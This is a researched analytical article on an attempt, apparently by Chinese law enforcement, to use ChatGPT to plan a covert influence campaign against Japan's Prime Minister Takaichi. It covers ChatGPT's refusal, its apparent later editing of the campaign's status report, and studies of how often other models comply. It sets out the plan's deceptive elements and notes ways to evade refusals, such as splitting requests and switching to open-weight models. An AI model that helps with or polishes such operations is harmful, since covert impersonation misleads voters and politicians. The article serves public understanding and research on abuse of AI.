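# The Chinese-linked attempt to plan a smear campaign against Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi with ChatGPT

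## Takaichi, Beijing and covert influence operations before the request

In mid-October 2025 a user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister of Japan on 21 October, but the model refused. At the end of the month the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without the model's help. OpenAI banned the account and linked its user to Chinese law enforcement. Its investigators also found matching hashtags and memes, which almost nobody had viewed, on X, the Japanese art-sharing site Pixiv, Blogspot and YouTube. The company published the case on 25 February 2026 in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, used the user's own term for the work when he told reporters that "these cyber special operations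 are large scale, resource intensive and sustained", as Axios reported in *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

The evidence is of two kinds. Anyone could look up the posts. For the conversations with ChatGPT, the public depends on OpenAI's account.

### Takaichi's October

Takaichi has sat in the House of Representatives since 1993, except between 2003 and 2005. She was minister for internal affairs and communications twice, and minister for economic security from 2022 to 2024. In September 2025 Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba announced his resignation, after the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) did badly in two national elections. On 4 October Takaichi won the runoff to succeed him as party president, by 185 votes to Shinjirō Koizumi's 156, and became the first woman to lead the party.

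As LDP leader, Takaichi still needed to win a vote in the Diet, Japan's parliament, to become prime minister. By 10 October the LDP's long-time partner Komeito had decided to leave the coalition. The Diet elected her on 21 October. She was therefore the favourite for the premiership, but not yet prime minister, when the user made the request, which OpenAI dates only to "mid-October". OpenAI writes of an operation against "the Japanese prime minister", a title she gained some days after the request.

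### The message on Inner Mongolia

OpenAI says the request was triggered by Takaichi's public criticism of the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, but does not describe the occasion. The subject and dates fit a message she wrote as president of a parliamentary alliance supporting Southern Mongolia. Activists presented the message at two conferences in the Diet's buildings, on 1 and 9 October.

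Inner Mongolia is an autonomous region of northern China, bordering the independent state of Mongolia. The Chinese government regards it as part of China, while activists in exile call it Southern Mongolia, a name that presents it as part of a single Mongol homeland. The organisers, among them the Inner Mongolian People's Party and the Southern Mongolian Congress, wanted to protest against what they regard as a Chinese occupation and to assert a right to independence, according to the Office of Tibet, Japan (2025), the Dalai Lama's liaison office in Tokyo. Its representative, Tsewang Gyalpo Arya, told the first conference that Mongolia declared independence in 1911, as the Qing dynasty fell, and signed a treaty of mutual recognition with Tibet in 1913. Arya said Beijing can claim these lands only by treating the Mongol Yuan and Manchu Qing dynasties as Chinese.

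The dispute is also about how China treats the Mongolians who live there, which a person can object to without wanting a new border. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi* (2025) listed Mongolians in China, along with Uyghurs and Tibetans, among the peoples of Asia who face severe oppression.

The English version of Takaichi's text comes from SMHRIC (2025), the Southern Mongolian Human Rights Information Center, an advocacy group in New York. She sent greetings on the centenary of a "movement for freedom and independence" and praised the Mongolians who had struggled to preserve their language, history and culture. In the sentence most likely to annoy Beijing, she wrote of her "deep indignation that the oppression by the Chinese Communist Party continues". She conceded that Japan's options "may be limited", and asked her readers to speak up together and make more people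 aware of the issue. She announced no policy and did not herself demand independence.

The event was more pointed than the wording of Takaichi's message. The hosts chose 1 October because it is China's National Day and, as SMHRIC wrote, they meant the date as a signal to the Chinese government. Tsakhia Elbegdorj, a former president of Mongolia, attended, and speakers from the Tibetan, Uyghur, Hong Kong and Taiwanese communities took part. On 1 October Takaichi was still a candidate in a party election. (SMHRIC's article, dated 11 October, wrongly calls her LDP president at the first event.) The same message carried more weight when the organisers presented it again on 9 October, because she was by then the probable next prime minister.

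China's reply is harder to verify. SMHRIC quotes Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, as saying that "politicizing and weaponizing human rights issues in order to vilify China" was "doomed to fail". The group gives no date for the remark, and the ministry's English transcripts for the two likeliest days do not contain it. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 9, 2025* (2025) covers flights to India, an abandoned spying case in Britain and nine other matters, but not Takaichi or Inner Mongolia. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 10, 2025* (2025) includes one question about Japanese politics, on Komeito's departure, and Guo declined to comment. He may have made the remark on another day, or in an exchange that the ministry left out of its English text. For now, the only source for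 the quotation is SMHRIC, a campaigning group with a stake in the dispute.

The ministry's documented statements about Takaichi that month were reserved and formal. Asia Business Daily's *China Urges Japan to Honor Commitments on History, Taiwan After Takaichi's Election* reports that after she was elected party leader, a spokesperson called the result Japan's internal affair and asked Japan to honour its commitments on history and Taiwan. Guo repeated both points on the day she took office, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 21, 2025* (2025). The request to ChatGPT came between those two statements. OpenAI ties the user to law enforcement, and nothing published shows that the Foreign Ministry knew of the plan, so the contrast between the statements and the request does not prove that the diplomats were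 acting deceptively.

Attention soon moved away from Inner Mongolia. On 31 October, at about the time the user returned with the status report, Takaichi met President Xi Jinping and told reporters that she had raised Hong Kong and Xinjiang. When one reporter asked specifically about Southern or Inner Mongolia, she answered that she had made Japan's position clear on Xinjiang, Hong Kong "and other such cases", according to the official translation, *Press Conference by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae regarding the Japan-China Summit Meeting* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2025). A week or so later, her remarks on Taiwan set off a diplomatic crisis, which the Italian institute ISPI describes in *Japan and China* (2025). Relations had still not recovered by 19 November 2026, when she left a regional summit in China without formal talks with Xi, as Japan Today reported in *Takaichi leaves China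 without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines*. The request to ChatGPT came before the crisis and so was not a response to it. The known grievance at the time was a short message to a conference of exiles.

### Covert influence operations and Spamouflage

A covert influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Operators use inauthentic accounts, which misrepresent who runs them, to make a state's argument look like the opinion of an ordinary resident. Their posts may be true, false or simply abusive. Xue Jian, China's consul general in Osaka, posts combative material on X for Japanese readers, but this is not covert because he uses his own name, so readers can discount what he says accordingly.

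The line between open and covert influence is not always clear. *Foreign narratives proliferate among Japanese X communities*, a study by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab in Washington, found that Xue reposts tourism pictures several times a day from accounts that almost nobody else interacts with. It concluded from this behaviour, without a confession or leaked document, that the accounts were very likely affiliated with the consul general. Attribution, the judgement of who is behind an operation, often relies on this kind of evidence and usually produces a probability rather than a certainty.

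A campaign that starts from newly registered fake accounts also struggles to reach people because the accounts have no followers, and generating text easily with AI doesn't solve that. In a Russian case in the same OpenAI publication, a user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. The most successful tweet drew over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful drew 57 from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the size of the following probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

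Spamouflage, which some researchers call Dragonbridge, is the Chinese network most relevant to this case. Graphika, a company that maps social media networks, described it in 2019. The name combines "spam" and "camouflage" because the accounts hid political posts among many irrelevant ones. In August 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, attributed the network to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement.

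Using police officers as propagandists makes more sense given the usual targets, who are dissidents and critics of the Communist Party, many of them abroad. In 2023, the US Department of Justice charged 34 officers of China's national police over a campaign to silence and harass such people in the United States and elsewhere. According to OpenAI's summary of the allegations, the officers used fake social media accounts, hacked into livestreams and tried to recruit sympathetic influencers. The alleged operation was much like the kind the ChatGPT user later wrote about. OpenAI links that user's activity to Spamouflage partly through a website it had already tied to the network in 2024.

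### Earlier operations against Japan

Chinese influence operations had targeted Japan before. In 2023, Japan began releasing wastewater from the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant into the sea. Chinese state media and Spamouflage accounts exaggerated the danger and presented the release as a global environmental catastrophe, according to DFRLab, which counts the campaign among the largest aimed at Japan in recent years. Boycotts and harassment of Japanese nationals followed in China, but state media had been openly promoting the same story there, so it is unclear how much the fake accounts contributed.

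A year later the newspaper Nikkei uncovered a large network of accounts that spread disinformation in favour of independence for Okinawa, Japan's southernmost prefecture. The network's main audience was also Chinese-speaking. The plan against Takaichi targeted a different audience, since it involved Japanese internet users and complaints to Japanese politicians.

DFRLab also mapped 66 accounts that carried or engaged with foreign narratives in Japanese, using data from May 2023 to July 2024. The most popular account in its pro-Russian cluster, Himuro, averaged 235,000 views per post. DFRLab found no sign that a foreign government ran the account and considered its owner an independent blogger. Himuro had grown from 600 followers to over 150,000 in less than two years, which DFRLab attributed partly to posts about Japanese domestic politics. A foreign operator who wanted Japanese readers would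 have been competing with independent bloggers like this one.

Specialists had long considered Japan a hard target for foreign influence operations. *Japan's 'Free and Open Indo-Pacific' and Russian and Chinese Information Influence*, a paper by Aoi, Innes and colleagues published in the same autumn as the ChatGPT request, lists the usual reasons: a cohesive society, a media market dominated by a few newspaper and television groups, and surveys in which some 85 to 90 per cent of Japanese view China and Russia unfavourably. But this protection may be weakening. Sanseito, a populist party hostile to immigration, did well in the July 2025 upper house election, and the paper suggests that such shifts may have made covert manipulation more attractive to Beijing and Moscow. If so, the sensible approach would be to attack Japanese politicians over Japanese grievances without mentioning China, because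 few Japanese are receptive to praise for it. Most of the plan that the user brought to ChatGPT fits that approach. Whether it could have worked is a separate question, and the paper warns against the habit of treating a campaign's existence as evidence of its impact.

Governments in the Indo-Pacific are reluctant to name the states behind interference, partly for diplomatic reasons and partly because the proof may expose their own intelligence work. Naming those states then tends to fall to private firms, which helps to explain why this case reached the public through an American company.

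### OpenAI's threat reports

OpenAI has published reports on the abuse of its models since early 2024, and now does so every few months. Each describes cases in which the company banned accounts, including who the users seem to have been, what they did with the model and how much effect it had. The February 2026 edition has seven cases, including two scam operations in Cambodia and a content farm linked to the Russian outlet Rybar. In the accompanying announcement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI says the report is meant to help the industry and wider society recognise such threats. The previous edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), appeared in October 2025, the month of the Takaichi request. In it, the company said it looks for patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions".

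These reports draw on material that outside researchers almost never get. A researcher who studies X sees the finished post, while OpenAI can also see the draft, the instructions and sometimes the memo to the boss. But the company chooses which cases to publish and what to quote, and users do not always type the truth. In the Cambodian cases, OpenAI says it could not verify the sums the scammers seemed to be making, because the figures came from their own messages. Status reports deserve the same caution, since their writers have an obvious motive to make the work look impressive.

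OpenAI also sees only what happens on its own service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what users ask it. Versions of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen are open-weight, and the user's texts referred to locally installed models of this kind. Someone whose request ChatGPT refused could give it to one of these models instead, and OpenAI would have no record of the answer.

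## The plan ChatGPT refused to help with, mid-October 2025

The user already had a draft of the plan when they turned to ChatGPT. The only public version is OpenAI's summary, which lists six main elements and describes each in a sentence or two. Most of the elements took up arguments that people in Japan were already having.

### The six elements

The first element was to post negative comments about Takaichi and amplify them. Amplifying usually means having other accounts like, repost and answer a comment so that it looks more popular than it is. OpenAI does not name the intended audience, but it was probably Japanese social media users. Takaichi had many real critics, including the members of her own party who had just voted for someone else. The comments would have been deceptive because readers would have taken them for the independent views of ordinary people, not because they were harsh.

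The user next proposed setting up fake email accounts and posing as foreign residents to complain to Japanese politicians about Takaichi's stance on immigrants. Immigration was a prominent issue that autumn. Japan's foreign population had reached a record of nearly four million by mid-2025, and Sanseito had campaigned in the summer under the slogan "Japanese First". Takaichi had opened her bid for the party leadership in September by complaining about foreign tourists kicking the deer in Nara. Foreign residents cannot vote in national elections, so writing to politicians is one of the few ways they can make themselves heard.

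The emails are the clearest deception in the plan because they involve impersonation. They could also have harmed the people the user wanted to imitate, since a politician who discovers that some of these letters are forged has reason to doubt the genuine ones. It is less clear whether they would have harmed Takaichi, because many voters wanted stricter rules for foreigners and might have seen complaints from foreigners as confirmation that she was on their side.

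The third line of attack was the cost of living. Rice had roughly doubled in price in the year to spring 2025, and for most of the year wages rose more slowly than prices. The user wanted to reach the general public and generate "online pressure" by using fake social media accounts and "co-opting local internet users". OpenAI does not explain the second phrase, which could mean paying people, persuading them or spreading what they had already written. In any of these cases the complaints about prices might have been sincere. The deception lay in the fake accounts and in hiding who was organising the pressure. Takaichi was hardly responsible for the prices, since she had not yet taken office as prime minister, although she had served in several earlier governments.

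Fourth, the user wanted to accuse her of far-right leanings. This was probably aimed at moderate voters, though OpenAI does not specify an audience. Takaichi is on the right of the LDP and had often visited Yasukuni, the Tokyo shrine that honours Japan's war dead, including convicted war criminals. Her views on history and on foreigners also worried Komeito, although it left the coalition mainly because of the LDP's handling of political money. So this accusation, too, was part of a real debate in Japan, and a foreign operator repeating it does not make it false. Whether it was made honestly would depend on the evidence offered, and OpenAI's summary of the draft includes none.

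The fifth element of the plan was to stir up anger against US tariffs. Under a deal from July 2025, the United States charges a 15 per cent tariff on most Japanese goods, and Japan promised to invest 550 billion dollars in America. Japanese exporters had good reason to resent the terms. But Takaichi's predecessor had agreed to them, and during the leadership race she had said that Japan might have to renegotiate if the deal proved unfair. A reader angry about tariffs therefore had no particular reason to be angry with her. Even accurate posts could have misled readers about their purpose, which OpenAI describes as using relations with America to distract from relations with China.

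Only the sixth element responded to Takaichi's message about Inner Mongolia. The user proposed spreading positive comments about actual conditions there. This did not draw on any grievance in Japan. OpenAI does not say who the comments were meant for or whether they would have been true. Because the campaign was covert, they would presumably have looked like the impressions of travellers or residents with no official connection. This was probably the weakest element for a Japanese audience, because most Japanese people view China unfavourably.

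The other five elements targeted her standing as a politician and did not depend on her having mentioned Inner Mongolia. Someone reading a post about the price of rice could not have guessed that the dispute behind it concerned the rights of Mongolians in China. OpenAI does not say how much effort the user meant to put into each element, so the praise for Inner Mongolia may have mattered more to the planner than its place at the end of the list suggests.

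### What the refusal covered

The user wanted ChatGPT to help design and refine the campaign. OpenAI said that ChatGPT "refused to provide advice on this plan" and that the user "paused their inputs". The user already had the six ideas, but the refusal meant they didn't get anything a capable model might have added, such as better wording, a schedule or a warning about weak points.

Several news reports described the request differently than OpenAI did. Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* says the user asked ChatGPT "to post and spread negative comments" about her. SC Media's *OpenAI: ChatGPT weaponized in Chinese influence campaign*, a summary of a story in The Register, says ChatGPT rejected "multiple prompts" to publish and amplify such comments. Both versions seem to turn the first element of the plan into an instruction to the chatbot. In OpenAI's account,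 the user asked for help planning a campaign that would post and amplify the comments. The company does not say how many prompts there were.

The word "weaponized" is also wrong for this part of the case, since the model gave no help with the plan. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) can mislead too, though less seriously, because its opening sentence lists the smear campaign in a story about the misuse of ChatGPT without mentioning that the model refused. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) correctly reports that the model refused to help plan an online campaign, as does Axios.

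OpenAI has not published the prompts or the refusal, or named the model version. It chose to leave out the text in this case, since the same publication includes a translated extract from a Cambodian scammer's status report. The text would help show how good the refusal was, because a model can decline outright, decline but then offer something close to what the user wanted, or refuse at first and give in after repeated requests. OpenAI's statement that the model gave no advice counts against the last two possibilities, but outsiders cannot check it. They also cannot repeat the test, because they don't know which model the user was talking to. OpenAI's website listed GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o among its latest models that month, and the user could have been using any of these or an older one.

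The account stayed open after the refusal, and at the end of October the same user returned and asked ChatGPT to edit a text. OpenAI banned the account after that but has not said when. It also has not said whether the refused request alerted its investigators or whether they found it only when they looked back through the account.

### OpenAI's rules in October 2025

OpenAI's usage policies set rules for its users, who may lose access if they break them. Its Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, so it is more directly relevant to a refusal.

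OpenAI had posted a new version of its usage policies by 3 October 2025, but it took effect only on 29 October, so an older version, last revised in January, formally applied to the request. The new version, *Usage policies* (OpenAI, 2025), forbids using the company's services to "manipulate or deceive people". It names deceit, spam and impersonation, as well as political campaigning, lobbying and foreign or domestic election interference. The older policies already prohibited some of these uses. In the Model Spec of 27 October, two days before the change, OpenAI (2025) noted that its usage policies prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including "the generation of political messaging at scale".

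The new policies do not mention covert influence operations by name, but their ban on impersonation clearly covers the fake emails. The restriction on political campaigning fits the plan less well. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* now defines political campaigning as generating or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. In mid-October, Takaichi was a candidate only in a vote of the Diet, and no public election was due.

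The closest rule in the Model Spec is "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views". It bars models from giving advice, instructions or content specifically designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. One of OpenAI's examples of a forbidden request is a question about how to turn Indian voters against their current government. With Japan in place of India, the example would be very close to the plan against Takaichi. OpenAI gives the rule "root" authority. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that neither users nor developers can override rules with this authority.

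A second rule, on illicit behaviour, matches the form of the request even more closely. When someone asks for help with such behaviour, the model should refuse to give guidance, actionable steps or "improvements to user-provided plans". It is less certain that OpenAI would class the whole campaign as illicit. The company concedes in the same passage that the Spec does not specifically address some abuses, such as spam, because they depend on how people use a text after the model writes it. OpenAI deals with those mainly by other means, such as monitoring accounts.

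The 27 October edition of the Model Spec appeared after the request, but the rule on political views was almost certainly already in force in mid-October. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, includes it in a list of rules drawn from the February 2025 edition.

Models do not always follow their makers' written rules. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, measured how well models follow their own makers' published guidelines. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 scored 79 per cent on average, but lower on avoiding political manipulation. The Russian case in the February 2026 publication also suggests that ChatGPT did not refuse consistently. A user linked to Rybar asked it to edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. Other prompts outlined a campaign in Madagascar that included inflaming protests. OpenAI mentions no refusal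 in that case. It emphasised the refusal in the Takaichi case and would have had good reason to mention another, though the omission does not prove that the model complied with every request.

OpenAI's usage rules also mattered more than they had a year earlier. In April 2025 the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in its framework for assessing the dangers of new models, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), so it relied more on refusals and on catching abusers after release.

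### What has changed since

OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, keeps the same wording for the ban on political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. The 2025 text required OpenAI's approval for national security and intelligence purposes, and the new one adds law enforcement, which bears directly on a user with police connections. A police officer who used ChatGPT to plan any operation without that approval would now be breaking the rules. This would do little to stop someone already hiding their purpose, but it gives OpenAI a simpler ground for closing the account.

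OpenAI rewrote more of the Model Spec in the edition of 29 October 2026, which groups its guidance under five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced them: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Two of them bear on covert campaigns. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of what the model does, and facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Helping to flood a country with fake opinions would be hard to reconcile with either value.

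The practical difference is probably small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new edition "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. The "red lines", OpenAI's most basic commitments, are unchanged, and they already ruled out using its models for targeted or scaled manipulation. A new passage may matter more for cases like this one. It explains how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what a person intends. OpenAI presents this mainly as a way to be more helpful, but a saved record of a refused smear campaign is also a reason for caution when the same person returns with a related text.

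### Where permitted persuasion ends

ChatGPT can still help people argue against Takaichi. The 2025 Model Spec allows political content for a broad audience, including content about a specific politician, and gives a persuasive speech for an election candidate as an example of what the model should write. A voter in Osaka could have asked for an article attacking her record on prices, or a real foreign resident for help with a letter to a member of the Diet.

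The model should refuse when the message exploits its audience's weaknesses. OpenAI's examples include a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, and a series of posts that uses the economic anxieties of 18-to-25-year-olds in Britain to stir anti-government feeling among them. In both cases the model should offer to write an untargeted version instead. The cost-of-living part of the user's plan resembles the British example but was aimed at a wider audience.

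This test concerns the audience, but the main problem with the plan against Takaichi was that it concealed who was speaking. The definition of covert influence operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) also depends on such concealment. The same letter can therefore be acceptable from one sender and part of a covert operation from another.

A model has only the text and whatever the user reveals about its purpose, so it usually cannot tell who will sign the letter. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in its October 2025 threat report, which described a "gray zone" of requests, such as translations, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. The Takaichi request was outside that zone because the user included the fake residents and fake accounts in the plan itself. A more careful operator could have asked for one complaint about immigration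 policy and, on another day, one post about rice. ChatGPT would probably have written both, because under the Spec models should assume good intentions when the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar later case, involving a group of accounts that apparently existed to support the Chinese government's priorities. OpenAI's models refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". But the same group did get ChatGPT to add text to pictures for posts claiming that ordinary people were subsidising AI's electricity. The attacks were recognisable as abuse, while the electricity posts looked like something any annoyed customer might write.

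OpenAI prohibits some lawful persuasion. Political parties in many democracies may legally produce thousands of messages and aim them at chosen groups of voters, but they may not use ChatGPT to do it. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* confirmed that the company kept this ban for the 2026 elections. The user's plan violated OpenAI's rules whether or not it broke any Japanese law.

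The 2025 Spec is looser about editing than about advice. A model should generally translate, summarise or correct text a user supplies, even if it would have refused to write it, provided it adds nothing harmful. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has a text gains little from having it tidied. The exception seems to extend to the rule on political manipulation, which is in the Spec's chapter on restricted content, but not to correcting instructions for illicit activities. An account of what a campaign has already done is much easier to treat as ordinary office writing than a plan for a future campaign, which is close to such instructions.

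## The status report ChatGPT was asked to edit, and the use of other AI models

At the end of October, about two weeks after the refusal, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on an operation against Takaichi. She had become prime minister in the meantime, and the operation had apparently started. OpenAI has not published any of the status report either, so outsiders know its contents only from a short summary.

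OpenAI says the report was about "clearly the same campaign" as the plan. Its essay *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, released the same day, uses the more careful phrase "what appeared to be the campaign's implementation". The evidence for a match is good, because five of the plan's six elements reappeared as the report's main topics: negative comments, immigration, living conditions, far-right links and tariffs. Any critic of Takaichi might have picked one or two of these, but the same user would be unlikely to list the same five for a different campaign.

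The missing element was the praise for conditions in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI doesn't say why. The operators may have decided it was useless with a Japanese audience, another team may have taken it over, or the user may just have left it out of this report. OpenAI says Inner Mongolia was the subject that provoked the operation, but it had dropped out of the paperwork within about two weeks.

The matching topics don't show that the operators carried out every part of the plan. OpenAI does not say whether anyone sent the emails from fake foreign residents, which were the plan's clearest deception. The immigration part of the status report could have covered hundreds of emails or a few posts. The user did claim that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support. This may have been an attempt to carry out the earlier idea of "co-opting local internet users", but that is a guess. The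 report did not name the influencers, and OpenAI does not say whether any of them agreed.

The user's claim that the operation had launched a set of hashtags was much easier to check, because one of them means "right-wing symbiont", a phrase hardly anyone would use by chance. OpenAI found it on several sites next to memes attacking Takaichi. The earliest posts that OpenAI dates exactly are from 27 October, so the user was probably describing only a few days of work. The user also recorded that the platforms had taken down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in those first days. Someone who only wanted to impress a superior might have left that out, although it would also help excuse poor results.

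### Why ChatGPT might edit a report on a plan it had refused

OpenAI says that the user asked ChatGPT to edit the Takaichi report, but doesn't explicitly say that ChatGPT did so. It very probably did, since OpenAI also says that the user "used ChatGPT to edit periodic status reports" and mentions no refusal to edit any of them.

OpenAI does not explain why ChatGPT would edit the status report after refusing to help with the plan. The report listed hashtags, negative comments and approaches to influencers as parts of an operation against a named politician, which should look suspicious even to a reader who has never seen the plan. The request therefore does not fit easily into the "gray zone" of ambiguous requests that OpenAI described in its October 2025 threat report, although polishing someone's prose might otherwise belong there.

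The status report might have read like routine administration if it used the bland vocabulary Chinese officials have for this kind of work. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank in Washington, describes an industry that monitors and steers online opinion in the name of "maintaining social stability".

A more direct explanation is that the Model Spec was looser about correcting a user's text than about giving advice. ChatGPT may also have missed what the text was about, or not known about the earlier conversation. It can draw on past chats, but users can switch this off, and OpenAI does not say what the settings were on this account.

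Chinese operators had used ChatGPT for office work before. In June 2025, OpenAI's investigators described propagandists who had used it to write performance reviews of their work for their bosses, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). The October 2025 report describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by people it classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk. The user did not ask ChatGPT to build the system.

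Large organisations use status reports to decide which teams get money and which methods other teams should copy, so editing one is not necessarily harmless. If ChatGPT made the Takaichi report clearer or more persuasive, it helped the operation slightly, though probably not in a way that any Japanese voter would have noticed.

The status reports showed investigators parts of the operation they could hardly have seen otherwise. Without the one on Takaichi, OpenAI would have known only about a plan that ChatGPT had refused to help with, and would have had no hashtag to search for. Ben Nimmo told reporters that the user's activity had "revealed a lot about China's strategy for covert influence operations and transnational repression", Axios reported.

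But this is a weaker argument for editing the report than it seems, because the user had already pasted in the text, and OpenAI would have had the hashtag even if ChatGPT had refused. A refusal might have kept OpenAI from seeing the next report, if the user had then given up on ChatGPT. After the first refusal, the user came back in about two weeks. A long series of refusals might have driven the user away, and much of what OpenAI learned came from the series of reports, not from the Takaichi report alone.

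### The organisation in the user's other reports

Most of the user's activity consisted of editing periodic reports on the wider "cyber special operations" and had nothing to do with Takaichi. These reports contain most of what the public now knows about the size of the operations, and nearly all the figures come from the user.

According to one report, the user's province had 300 operators. Other updates mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere in China. Nothing published shows that every province has such a team or that the teams are the same size, so the national total can't be calculated from the provincial figure. OpenAI says only that there are "at least hundreds" of operators.

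The user described working on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat and on more than 300 foreign platforms. The operators supposedly had thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and had made millions of posts on the Chinese networks but only tens of thousands on the foreign ones. The user also referred to over 100 tactics, which the reports sorted into themes such as manipulating narratives, suppressing content and putting psychological pressure on people. It is unclear from this total how many of the tactics the operators used regularly, and OpenAI itself writes of "dozens" when it describes what they did.

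Dissidents were the main targets. The user described false complaints meant to get their accounts suspended, a fake obituary for a living activist, and operators posing as US immigration officials to frighten a critic in America. The reports also connected online work with arrests and interrogations inside China and with hostile posters near relatives' homes there. OpenAI found online traces that matched several of these claims, including the obituary, but could not check the claims about offline activity.

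The writer of a status report has reasons to exaggerate success, but some of the figures are unflattering, which makes the overall picture more believable. In one update, the user recorded that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than one in 300, had received over 300 shares or comments.

Ohlberg's research also makes the general picture more plausible, because it draws on company websites, procurement records and other Chinese sources independent of this user. She found that police bureaus, propaganda departments and even hospitals and courts routinely buy services that track what people say about them online. Some authorities in small cities with little international exposure now also want their suppliers to cover Western platforms and give them control of thousands of inauthentic accounts. A provincial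 police operation with thousands of accounts would be consistent with these purchases and requests.

Her study also helps explain why there was so much paperwork, since someone has to write up the work that managers measure. Companies sell Chinese agencies software for managing the people who post comments. The main features of one such product, from the firm Beijing Wisdom Star, are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance.

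### Whether another model took ChatGPT's place

OpenAI says the operation against Takaichi seems to have gone ahead without its model, and that the posts it found did not appear to come from its models. It does not say that another model did the work ChatGPT had refused to do, though some commentary on the case states as fact that the operations used Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

The information about Chinese models comes from the user, who claimed in a monthly report that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8. OpenAI could not confirm this. Other updates referred to using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, content creation and internal documents, mostly with open-weight models on the operators' own machines. OpenAI's opening summary says the effort "appears" to involve these models, which is firmer than the detailed passage later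 in the report. Neither passage connects any of the three named models to the Takaichi campaign.

Two of the three models generate text: DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. YOLOv8 recognises objects in images, which would help with monitoring but not with writing a plan or a post. None of the three generates images, but one Pixiv account using the operation's hashtag had posted five cartoons, four of which were listed as AI-generated. If that label is right and the account belonged to the operation, the operators used at least one other AI tool that nobody has identified.

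The operators may not have used another model to plan the campaign after ChatGPT refused. The user already had six ideas when it refused, and five of them appeared in the report with little apparent change, as one would expect if the operators had gone ahead with the draft. Another model might have improved the details in ways that OpenAI's summary doesn't show, but there is no evidence that one did.

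There is better evidence of switching models in other cases. OpenAI's October 2025 report mentions an influence operation that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had exposed earlier that year. The operation was linked to an actor that OpenAI had banned in 2024. The same report describes Chinese-speaking hackers who asked ChatGPT to research what they could automate with DeepSeek, and Russian operators who used ChatGPT to write prompts for another company's video generator. OpenAI could not confirm which model the hackers or the Russian operators eventually used.

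### How often other models comply

Nobody has published a test of whether DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5 would help with a request like this one. The closest measurement in time comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. In September 2025 it reported that R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). R1-0528 is an updated R1 and was the most secure of the DeepSeek models CAISI tested.

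CAISI's testers were actively trying to get past the models' safeguards, so the 94 per cent figure does not measure how often R1 would go along with a plain request. The requests were also not specifically about political deception. CAISI answers to the US commerce secretary, a political appointee, whom its announcement quotes as saying that "American AI dominates". The result still suggests that R1's safeguards would not have stopped a determined user for long. The same evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

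Two studies from 2026 come closer to the subject, though they test newer models. For *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) collected claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. They kept those that would do harm if widely believed and that a fact-check had not found to be true, then asked 17 models to turn them into social media posts. They counted a model as complying if its post kept the claim as it was or made it worse. For comparison, they also used harmless political facts and well-documented facts that embarrass China, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs. The table shows the percentage of requests that some of the models complied with.

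| Model | Country of developer | State-backed claims | Harmless facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 13 | 70 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 25 | 88 | 24 |
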